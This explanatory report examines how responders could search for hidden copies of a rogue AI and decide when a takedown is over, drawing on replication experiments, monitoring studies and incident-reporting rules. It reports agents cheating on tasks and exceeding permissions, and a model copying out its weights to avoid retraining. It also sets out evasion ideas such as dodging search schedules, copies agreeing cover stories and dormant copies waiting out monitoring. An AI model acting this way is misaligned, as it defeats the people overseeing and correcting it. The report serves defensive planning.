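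A copy could also move to machines that responders have already checked. Suppose they check half a network on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, and never miss a copy on a machine they check. They will find any copy that stays where it is. If a copy moves to a random half overnight, they have a one in four chance of missing it, and a copy with access to the schedule can avoid both checks every time. Responders can prevent this movement by pausing the whole network during the search. If that is impossible, they can check machines in a random order and recheck some without warning.

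Going a long time without finding anything is also less reassuring with an AI than with weeds. Surviving weeds spread and become easier to find, so each year without a sighting is more reassuring than the one before. An AI that could wait would have no reason to spread until the search stopped. Responders who have kept a second detection method secret, as the Cisco case suggests they should, can save it for the end of the search.

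## Whether an AI could keep such a deception going

To keep responders fooled for weeks or months, a rogue AI would need working copies outside its developer's control, and money and machines to run them. It would also have to know what responders can see, keep its copies' stories consistent and wait without giving itself away. No AI system has shown all of these abilities together. The evidence is strongest for copying and weakest for hiding from people who are looking for it.

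### Copying itself to other machines

AISI measures this ability with simplified tasks, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy on a new machine and keep access to it. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

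In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

Three months later, Palisade Research showed that some models could now install working copies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent on one machine had to break into another that ran a deliberately insecure website, copy a model's weights and harness to it, and start the copy. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered requests.

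| Model | What it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Successes in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 4 of 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0 of 26 |

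Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 only nine months apart. Small models are improving too, since Qwen3.6-35B is the same size as the model that never succeeded.

The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Palisade started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and then left it alone. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

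The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and a password stored where an intruder could find it. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Outside a test, they would first have to find a vulnerable machine with a powerful enough accelerator, which Palisade thinks is probably the main obstacle.

The most successful agents copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, because they ran on Claude and GPT, which are hosted on their developers' servers. To copy itself, a Claude or GPT agent would have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode from a nonprofit that advises people on careers, says that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights. 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. So at present, the models that can most easily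 get their own weights are the ones anyone can download, and these are usually less capable.

Developers now give self-replication less formal weight than before. Palisade notes that Anthropic has dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger one of its stricter sets of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

### Paying for machines

A rogue AI would have to buy, rent or steal its computing power. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of its four runs. This is much worse than AISI's simplified tasks would suggest, perhaps because a real business requires judgement about what other people will pay for.

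An AI might not need an income at first. At the rents used earlier, $5,000 would keep a trillion-parameter model running for about eight days. The same amount could run a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B for more than three months on one accelerator at $2 an hour. A person could also provide the money. In Ånestrand's fictional timeline, most of the rogue AIs start with funds from people who want a share of the profits.

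### Hiding from a user, a monitor and an investigation

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR found that the agents' ability to start a rogue deployment depended on how closely people were watching.

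Many employees let an agent use all their permissions and do not review each action. METR found that agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee had, use it to run more agents, and hide this from casual checks by the employee. At Anthropic, that much computing power might have been enough to run about one copy of a leading model.

**Routine monitoring.** Companies also use automated monitors that read what agents do and alert a person if something looks wrong. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) points out that he planned this in private notes. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and monitors reading equivalent notes would have caught him almost immediately. Rein estimated that a hostile model trying to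 do anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

METR concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from a company that was investigating, or keep one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. To survive an investigation, an agent would have to keep its transcripts, cloud records, bills and credentials consistent with one another. But agents made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that made them stand out and giving incoherent explanations.

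The agents were also poor at judging which strategies would work. Rein described 16 strategies that would be effective against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, random guessing would usually get between 11 and 21 right, so the test could have missed a modest ability. The strategies also all came from one person and concerned one company.

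METR's conclusions describe models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". Its confidence in monitoring depends partly on models reasoning in words, and could weaken if more models leave harmful plans out of that reasoning, as Claude Mythos Preview did in tests.

The incidents of July 2026 fit METR's conclusions fairly well. AISI ended its agents' runs within an hour of noticing the attacks, and OpenAI's second clean-up stopped nearly all of its agents within days. OpenAI's failed first clean-up is harder to reconcile with METR's view, although the agents had to find a new way out. As far as anyone knows, the agents were not trying to hide from investigators, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well an agent could hide.

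### Waiting without feedback

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They said a loss of control would require long autonomous operation, which they considered "not yet feasible".

Agents have improved quickly since then. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Palisade, citing newer METR work, puts the doubling time at roughly four months. AISI found that progress on its hacking tasks had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. According to METR, agents can now finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks.

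However, in those projects an agent could easily check its progress. METR found agents much weaker where trial and error was difficult or risky, as it would be in a takedown. If responders went quiet, the AI could not tell whether they had given up or were secretly watching it. It might learn of a mistake only when they cut it off. Longer task lengths are therefore weak evidence that an AI could keep up a deception for months.

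Waiting takes no skill if an ordinary program starts a stored copy of the AI on a set date. The copy would then have to work out what had changed while it was off. Its passwords might no longer work, and responders might have learned to recognise its traffic. Nobody seems to have tested how well an agent copes with this.

### Keeping many copies consistent

Each extra copy is another source of evidence that could contradict the others. If responders compare the accounts of captured copies, two copies give one pair to check for conflicts, ten give 45 pairs and a hundred give 4,950. Copies also have different notes and histories, so one may have no record of what another has claimed.

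The copies could agree on a story by exchanging messages, but responders might find the messages. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board in July, and the board became one of the investigators' best records of what the agents had done.

Identical copies of an AI might be able to coordinate without messages. Two copies with the same weights, facing the same situation, are likely to make the same choice, and each could expect this of the other. Similarly, two friends who get separated in a town may both go to the main square because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. The idea that copies of an AI could use focal points to deceive investigators is conjecture.

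Two copies of an AI would probably be more likely than a larger group to choose the same cover story independently. Suppose each copy has ten plausible stories. Two copies that choose at random will match 10% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of choosing the same favourite, and otherwise picks at random from the other nine, they will match 50% of the time. But the chance that ten copies all choose the favourite is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. For a 90% chance that all ten choose it, each copy would have to choose it about 99% of the time.

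If copies are that predictable, responders could benefit too. A developer that has the weights could ask an isolated copy the same questions and learn which story the others would probably tell. The prediction would be less reliable if the rogue copies' notes had led them to a different story, but the copies would then have the same difficulty predicting one another.

The same problem could affect monitoring, because AI companies mostly use their own models to watch their own models. A monitor might overlook misconduct by another copy of the same model without any prior agreement. Developers can test for this by planting examples of misconduct and seeing whether the monitor reports them. 80,000 Hours says companies mostly do not consider such collusion a problem yet, and so do not run these tests at scale. In July 2026, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues warned in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus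 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that as developers hand more oversight to AI, people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

### Whether a hidden population could last

In 2024, METR described how a rogue AI could last a long time, in what it called the rogue replication threat model, where agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. METR argued that it could be impractical for authorities to shut down hidden clusters, though its researchers disagreed about how large the population of rogue agents was likely to become.

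The best argument for this view is that an AI could split into many small groups that share no accounts or machines, as some insurgent and criminal networks do. Suppose there are 100 groups and responders have a 95% chance of finding and removing each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But this calculation assumes that finding one group does not help responders find the others. Copies of the same model would probably choose similar hosting companies and make similar mistakes, so finding one group might make the others much easier to find.

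The deception would be harder to keep going if the AI needed conspicuous hardware, such as the trillion-parameter model's thirteen accelerators. Palisade expects models the size of Qwen3.6-27B to fit on high-end consumer hardware, which would make them easier to hide, but a model that small would probably be worse at deceiving anyone. Small models keep getting more capable, so it is unclear how long responders can rely on that weakness.

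Responders also depend on hardware owners to report what they notice. In Ånestrand's timeline, a cloud provider sees several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for unusually heavy workloads and realises that the customer may be an AI. Instead of telling the authorities, the provider or one of its employees copies the weights and sells them. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, argues that a model of roughly human ability would be so large that the rogue population could not exceed a few million. That might limit the damage, but responders could not realistically find and remove a few million copies one at a time.

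Another objection is that an AI cannot grow quickly and stay hidden. If each running copy has a 1% chance per day of doing something that responders notice, a single copy has a 74% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days, but ten copies have a 5% chance of all going unnoticed. Spreading by hacking would add to the risk, because failed attempts leave traces too. At the third step of one Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of a target machine 90 times but produced only six working copies. That leaves 14 machines with signs of a break-in but no working copy for every machine with one. Better software could improve this ratio, since many of the failures came from limits on time or on how much text the agent could handle.

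Palisade replies that a rogue AI could make up for conspicuous activity by spreading quickly. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Palisade cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that companies typically took ten days to detect an intrusion. This is a good argument that a rogue AI could spread before anyone stopped it, but it does not show that the AI could stay hidden, because responders would soon know that it existed.

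But growth and stealth conflict only while copies are running or spreading, and a stored copy does neither. The conflict is therefore a better reason to expect responders to notice a rogue AI than to believe they have removed all of it.

Forecasts of rapid growth have not been accurate so far. Ånestrand's timeline, written in May 2025, predicted that the first rogue AIs would appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 copies by November. By early October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed even one AI system spreading from machine to machine outside a test. People would have noticed 100,000 copies committing fraud and attacking infrastructure, though a few copies could have escaped notice.

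### Whether an AI would want to survive

Even a capable AI would need a reason to keep deceiving responders. The strongest evidence against such a motive is that researchers have looked for it and not found it in ordinary use. AISI reported in late 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models replicating spontaneously. METR said in 2026 that it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. In July, some of OpenAI's agents put their own runs at risk.

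Palisade replies that this could change as developers train models to pursue longer goals. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources, so training might reward survival even if nobody intended it to. Palisade also points to an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The experiment shows that a model can act to preserve itself under specific conditions, which the researchers had to create.

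A more ordinary motive is the pressure to finish a task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete them, or to appear to. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. In another case, it was told to use a particular AI model, but the account it had been given was out of credit, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power could start a rogue deployment to finish its task.

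This motive would normally disappear when the task ended or the agent gave up, which might be long before responders finished searching. It could last longer if agents passed unfinished work to one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or if the task had no end.

A person could also give an agent a lasting motive by telling it to keep running and avoid detection. Palisade treats the deliberate release of such an agent as a separate threat from an AI acting on its own initiative, and notes that criminals and state-backed hackers already have reasons to attempt it. So the lack of a survival motive in today's models is a good reason to doubt that one would begin a long deception by itself, but it should not reassure responders who do not know an agent's instructions.

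## Who declares the all-clear, and what follows if it is wrong

Somebody has to decide when a takedown is over, even if nobody can prove that every copy is gone. After an ordinary break-in, the organisation that owns the network decides. But once a rogue AI has spread to machines with different owners, no single owner can decide for all of them.

### Who holds which evidence

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
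|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own cluster, the original weights, training records and transcripts | Copies on outside machines |
| Cloud companies | Their customers' accounts, hardware use and stored disks | Which customers are fronts for the AI, and what runs at other companies |
| Network companies | The size, timing and destination of transfers | The contents of encrypted transfers, and disks that people carry |
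| Police | Seized machines, and records they obtain by court order | Machines abroad, and whether a seized copy was the only one |
| National cyber agencies | Reports from many victims, and secret intelligence | Private networks whose owners report nothing |
| AI institutes | How the model behaves in tests | Live traffic, bills and bank records |
| Foreign governments | Machines and companies on their own territory | Evidence that other governments keep secret |

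The table is inferred from what these bodies normally do, since no takedown has involved all of them. Even in the much simpler July 2026 incident, three companies held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face had logs of the attack, OpenAI had the agents, and another company's storage service held the stolen credentials that connected the two.

These bodies also have reasons not to share what they know. A developer may fear lawsuits, police may need to protect a prosecution, and a government may suspect that a foreign request to search its data centres is a pretext for spying. Any of them could honestly report that the systems it was responsible for were clean without knowing whether the others were.

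It is also unclear who could overrule them. Perez notes that the US Congress has not created a system for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt an AI system. If the harm were large enough, the decision would probably go to a head of government's security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by RAND, a US research organisation, in which participants played the US National Security Council's most senior committee and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A real committee would still depend on evidence from companies and other governments.

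### What the emergency plans cover

Plans for a "loss of control", the usual term for AI operating outside human control, concentrate on how to start a response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and fast, flexible containment measures. Its summary lists deception among the warning signs and cautions that models may behave differently in tests, but none of the summary's recommendations covers how to end an emergency or check that a deceptive AI is gone.

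In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a scale for measuring how serious the danger is. The paper lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to level 5, where controls have failed and corrective measures do not work. Evidence of strategic concealment is one sign of level 4.

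The levels depend on what people have observed, and their definitions include no rule for moving back down. If responders used the scale to decide when an incident was over, an AI that went completely quiet would look like progress towards level 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the scale to track the general risk from AI, not to close a particular incident. They recommend continuous monitoring because they think one-off tests will miss deception.

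Gruetzemacher says the most about the end of an incident. He separates accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction between trading systems, from adversarial cases in which an AI works against its responders. Accidents suit circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. In adversarial cases, responders should escalate through three classes of measures:

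| Class | Examples of measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, or isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, and denying the AI computing power across many sites |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production |

He expects a contained AI to use deception or persuasion to avoid removal. But his framework doesn't cover verification, so it has no test for when to end a step. He argues that a response can work even if verification works poorly. This is plausible for containment, because cutting a network stops even undetected copies from using it, but much less plausible for the decision to reconnect.

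### Duties to report an incident

A legal duty to report could at least ensure that some authority knows a takedown is under way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among recent rules that require developers to assess and mitigate loss-of-control threats.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to alert an authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report has to describe the incident and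 explain why it qualifies, but doesn't have to show that the AI is gone.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act sets no specific deadline, but a voluntary code of practice gives its signatories two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. They have five days if a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. They must then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Resolution is the nearest equivalent to an all-clear in these rules, but neither the Act nor the code requires proof that no copy of the model survives.

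New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but does not require proof that a rogue AI has been eradicated.

An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would involve the government more directly. A developer would set out its claims about a system's safety in a "national security case" before releasing it. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment. One could extend this idea to the end of an incident by requiring the developer to show that the weakened claim was true again, though this might be impossible for a claim such as "nobody outside the company has the weights".

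### Measures of last resort

If responders could not find every copy of an extremely dangerous AI, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure the copies run on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses options that the United States could in theory use alone, quickly and worldwide. It assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

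| Option | Intended effect | Main cost or risk | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Destroy or disable electronics on the ground | Loss of power, communications and computing, and possible nuclear retaliation | Copies in shielded buildings, and backups |
| Global internet shutdown | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | All existing copies |
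| "Digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up computing power | Deprive the AI of resources | Programs that people may be unable to stop | Stored copies |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Find the rogue AI and delete it | A second powerful AI that could escape control | Copies on disconnected disks |

The last column combines Vermeer's analysis with inference about stored copies.

Vermeer estimates that one warhead would produce a strong enough electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 warheads. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without trying it.

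The internet is hard to shut down because nobody runs it centrally. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate the root of its address directory are headquartered in the US, so the directory may be the easiest target. But other computers keep copies of its records, and an AI could connect to numerical addresses without using the directory. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. They would also lose much of their ability to search distant machines.

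He considers the AI tools more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might have whole data centres to run on, while its target would have to steal computing power. However, the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win. If it did win, responders would need to check that it, too, had stopped everywhere, which could mean a second takedown.

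Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing plans beforehand. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and draws on it, so the two sources do not independently support each other.

Uncertainty about surviving copies makes these decisions much harder. Suppose a pulse had a 99% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. It would destroy all of them 90% of the time if there were ten, 37% of the time if there were 100, and about once in 23,000 tries if there were 1,000. If one survivor could eventually do as much harm as the whole group, attacking 100 copies would be worthwhile only if the AI threatened at least 2.7 times as much harm as the attack would cause. With 1,000 copies, the ratio would be about 23,000. These figures overstate the case against attacking, because delaying the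 AI would have some value. But a leader who did not know how many copies existed would not know which ratio to use.

Some copies would also be more vulnerable than others. According to Vermeer, the damage to a device depends partly on whether it is switched on and how long its attached cables are. An unplugged disk would therefore probably be among the hardest copies to destroy, and it is also the hardest kind to find. He warns that if an AI could recover from backups, the attack would be "extremely counterproductive", because people would have crippled the computers and power they needed to fight the AI.

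A rogue AI could also plant false traces to make itself look more widespread than it is, and provoke a shutdown that does more harm than the AI could. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to require strong evidence of where the copies are, as well as evidence that the threat is real.

### An all-clear in stages

Responders can lift some measures while keeping others. Gruetzemacher argues that recovery can begin while an AI is contained but not yet neutralised, although recovery would be easier if the AI were gone.

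Perez describes a recent case that shows how a staged return can work. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could test its filter against that known method, whereas responders to a rogue AI would have the harder task of looking for copies that might not exist.

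A staged all-clear for a rogue AI could have five parts. Some are already standard practice when responding to human intruders, and the rest are proposals or inference.

| Part | What it would involve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Before lifting anything, responders specify which checks have to succeed and how much risk they will accept | NIST's guide already calls for criteria. Their content for an AI is inference |
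| Independent review | People who took no part in the clean-up examine the original records and publish any disagreement | CISA already recommends outside specialists for organisations that lack expertise. Publishing disagreement is inference |
| Lifting measures in steps | Responders first lift the measure that would help a surviving copy least | Anthropic restored access in stages, and Gruetzemacher proposes restarting computers in a diagnostic "safe mode". The order is inference |
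| Continued monitoring | Responders keep watching after each step | CISA already asks for days and weeks of extra monitoring. Waiting months for an AI is inference |
| Triggers for reopening | Responders agree beforehand which findings will bring measures back | Inference |

The criteria could draw on the eradication checklist and stopping rule described earlier. Reviewers would also need a right to see the evidence, since a developer could otherwise choose what to show them. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence that a stop depends on. The same access would help in deciding whether to end the stop.

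Each step has to last long enough for responders to notice a surviving copy. Suppose that after they lift a measure, a copy has a 5% chance each day of doing something they would notice. They would have to wait 45 days for a 90% chance of noticing it, since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.1. If the developer of the 10,000-accelerator cluster restarted a quarter of it immediately and another quarter every 45 days, the whole cluster would be running after 135 days. The idle accelerators would cost $32.4 million, half as much as keeping the whole cluster off for that time.

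This calculation does not apply to a copy that would stay dormant throughout. In Gruetzemacher's scenario of an AI that restarts after containment, a program reads the news to find out when the AI should restart. With such a program, the days after each announced step would be the most important to watch. Responders could announce small steps clearly and monitor them closely, so that a copy waiting for such an announcement might reveal itself while most restrictions were still in place.

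The response to a trigger should depend on the strength of the evidence. If 20 organisations are monitoring, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, there is an 18% chance of at least one false alarm a day. Restoring full containment after every alarm would be unworkable. One unexplained alert could instead delay the next step in easing containment, a confirmed trace of the AI could reverse the last step, and a running copy could bring back full containment. It would be sensible to show the exact triggers to the independent reviewers but not publish them, because a rogue AI could use them to work out how much it could do without setting them off.

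The final statement should list the systems it covers and the kinds of copy that responders cannot rule out. An example is "We found no running copies at these twelve companies, and stored copies may remain." This is less satisfying than "the threat is over", but other companies could use it to decide whether to keep looking.

### If the all-clear is wrong

OpenAI in effect gave an all-clear on 7 July 2026, when it resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI could respond on its own because it still controlled the cluster. If a rogue AI had copies on outside machines, responders might have to persuade dozens of companies to act again, and some of those companies might already have deleted their logs and rented the affected machines to new customers.

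Before standing down, responders could prepare for the possibility that the all-clear is wrong. Companies could agree to restore particular measures if a specified event occurred, and keep their logs and disk copies until monitoring ended. The network of contacts should also stay in place, including some who can be reached without using systems the AI once controlled.

A wrong all-clear would also make the next one less believable. North Carolina's education department complained publicly after PowerSchool's assurance that stolen data was gone turned out to be wrong. If a government shut down networks, declared the danger over and then asked to shut them down again, people might reasonably doubt its judgement and its next promise that the emergency would end.

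Responsibility for a wrong all-clear is also unsettled. Perez writes that US law has not determined who is accountable when a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be unjustified. A developer that ended a search early could save $480,000 a day while strangers bore most of the risk. The developer should therefore supply evidence for the all-clear but not decide alone. An independent body would have less to gain from reopening early, but it might be too cautious if people would blame it for a surviving copy and not for the cost of a long shutdown. Requiring it to publish its estimates of both risks would make either bias easier to see.

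If a copy reappears, where it is and how it got there can show which earlier assumption was wrong. For example, a copy that logs in with an old key suggests that responders missed a credential, and one on an unlisted server suggests that their inventory was incomplete. Responders can trace the mistake this way only if they wrote down what they assumed, and why, when they gave the all-clear.
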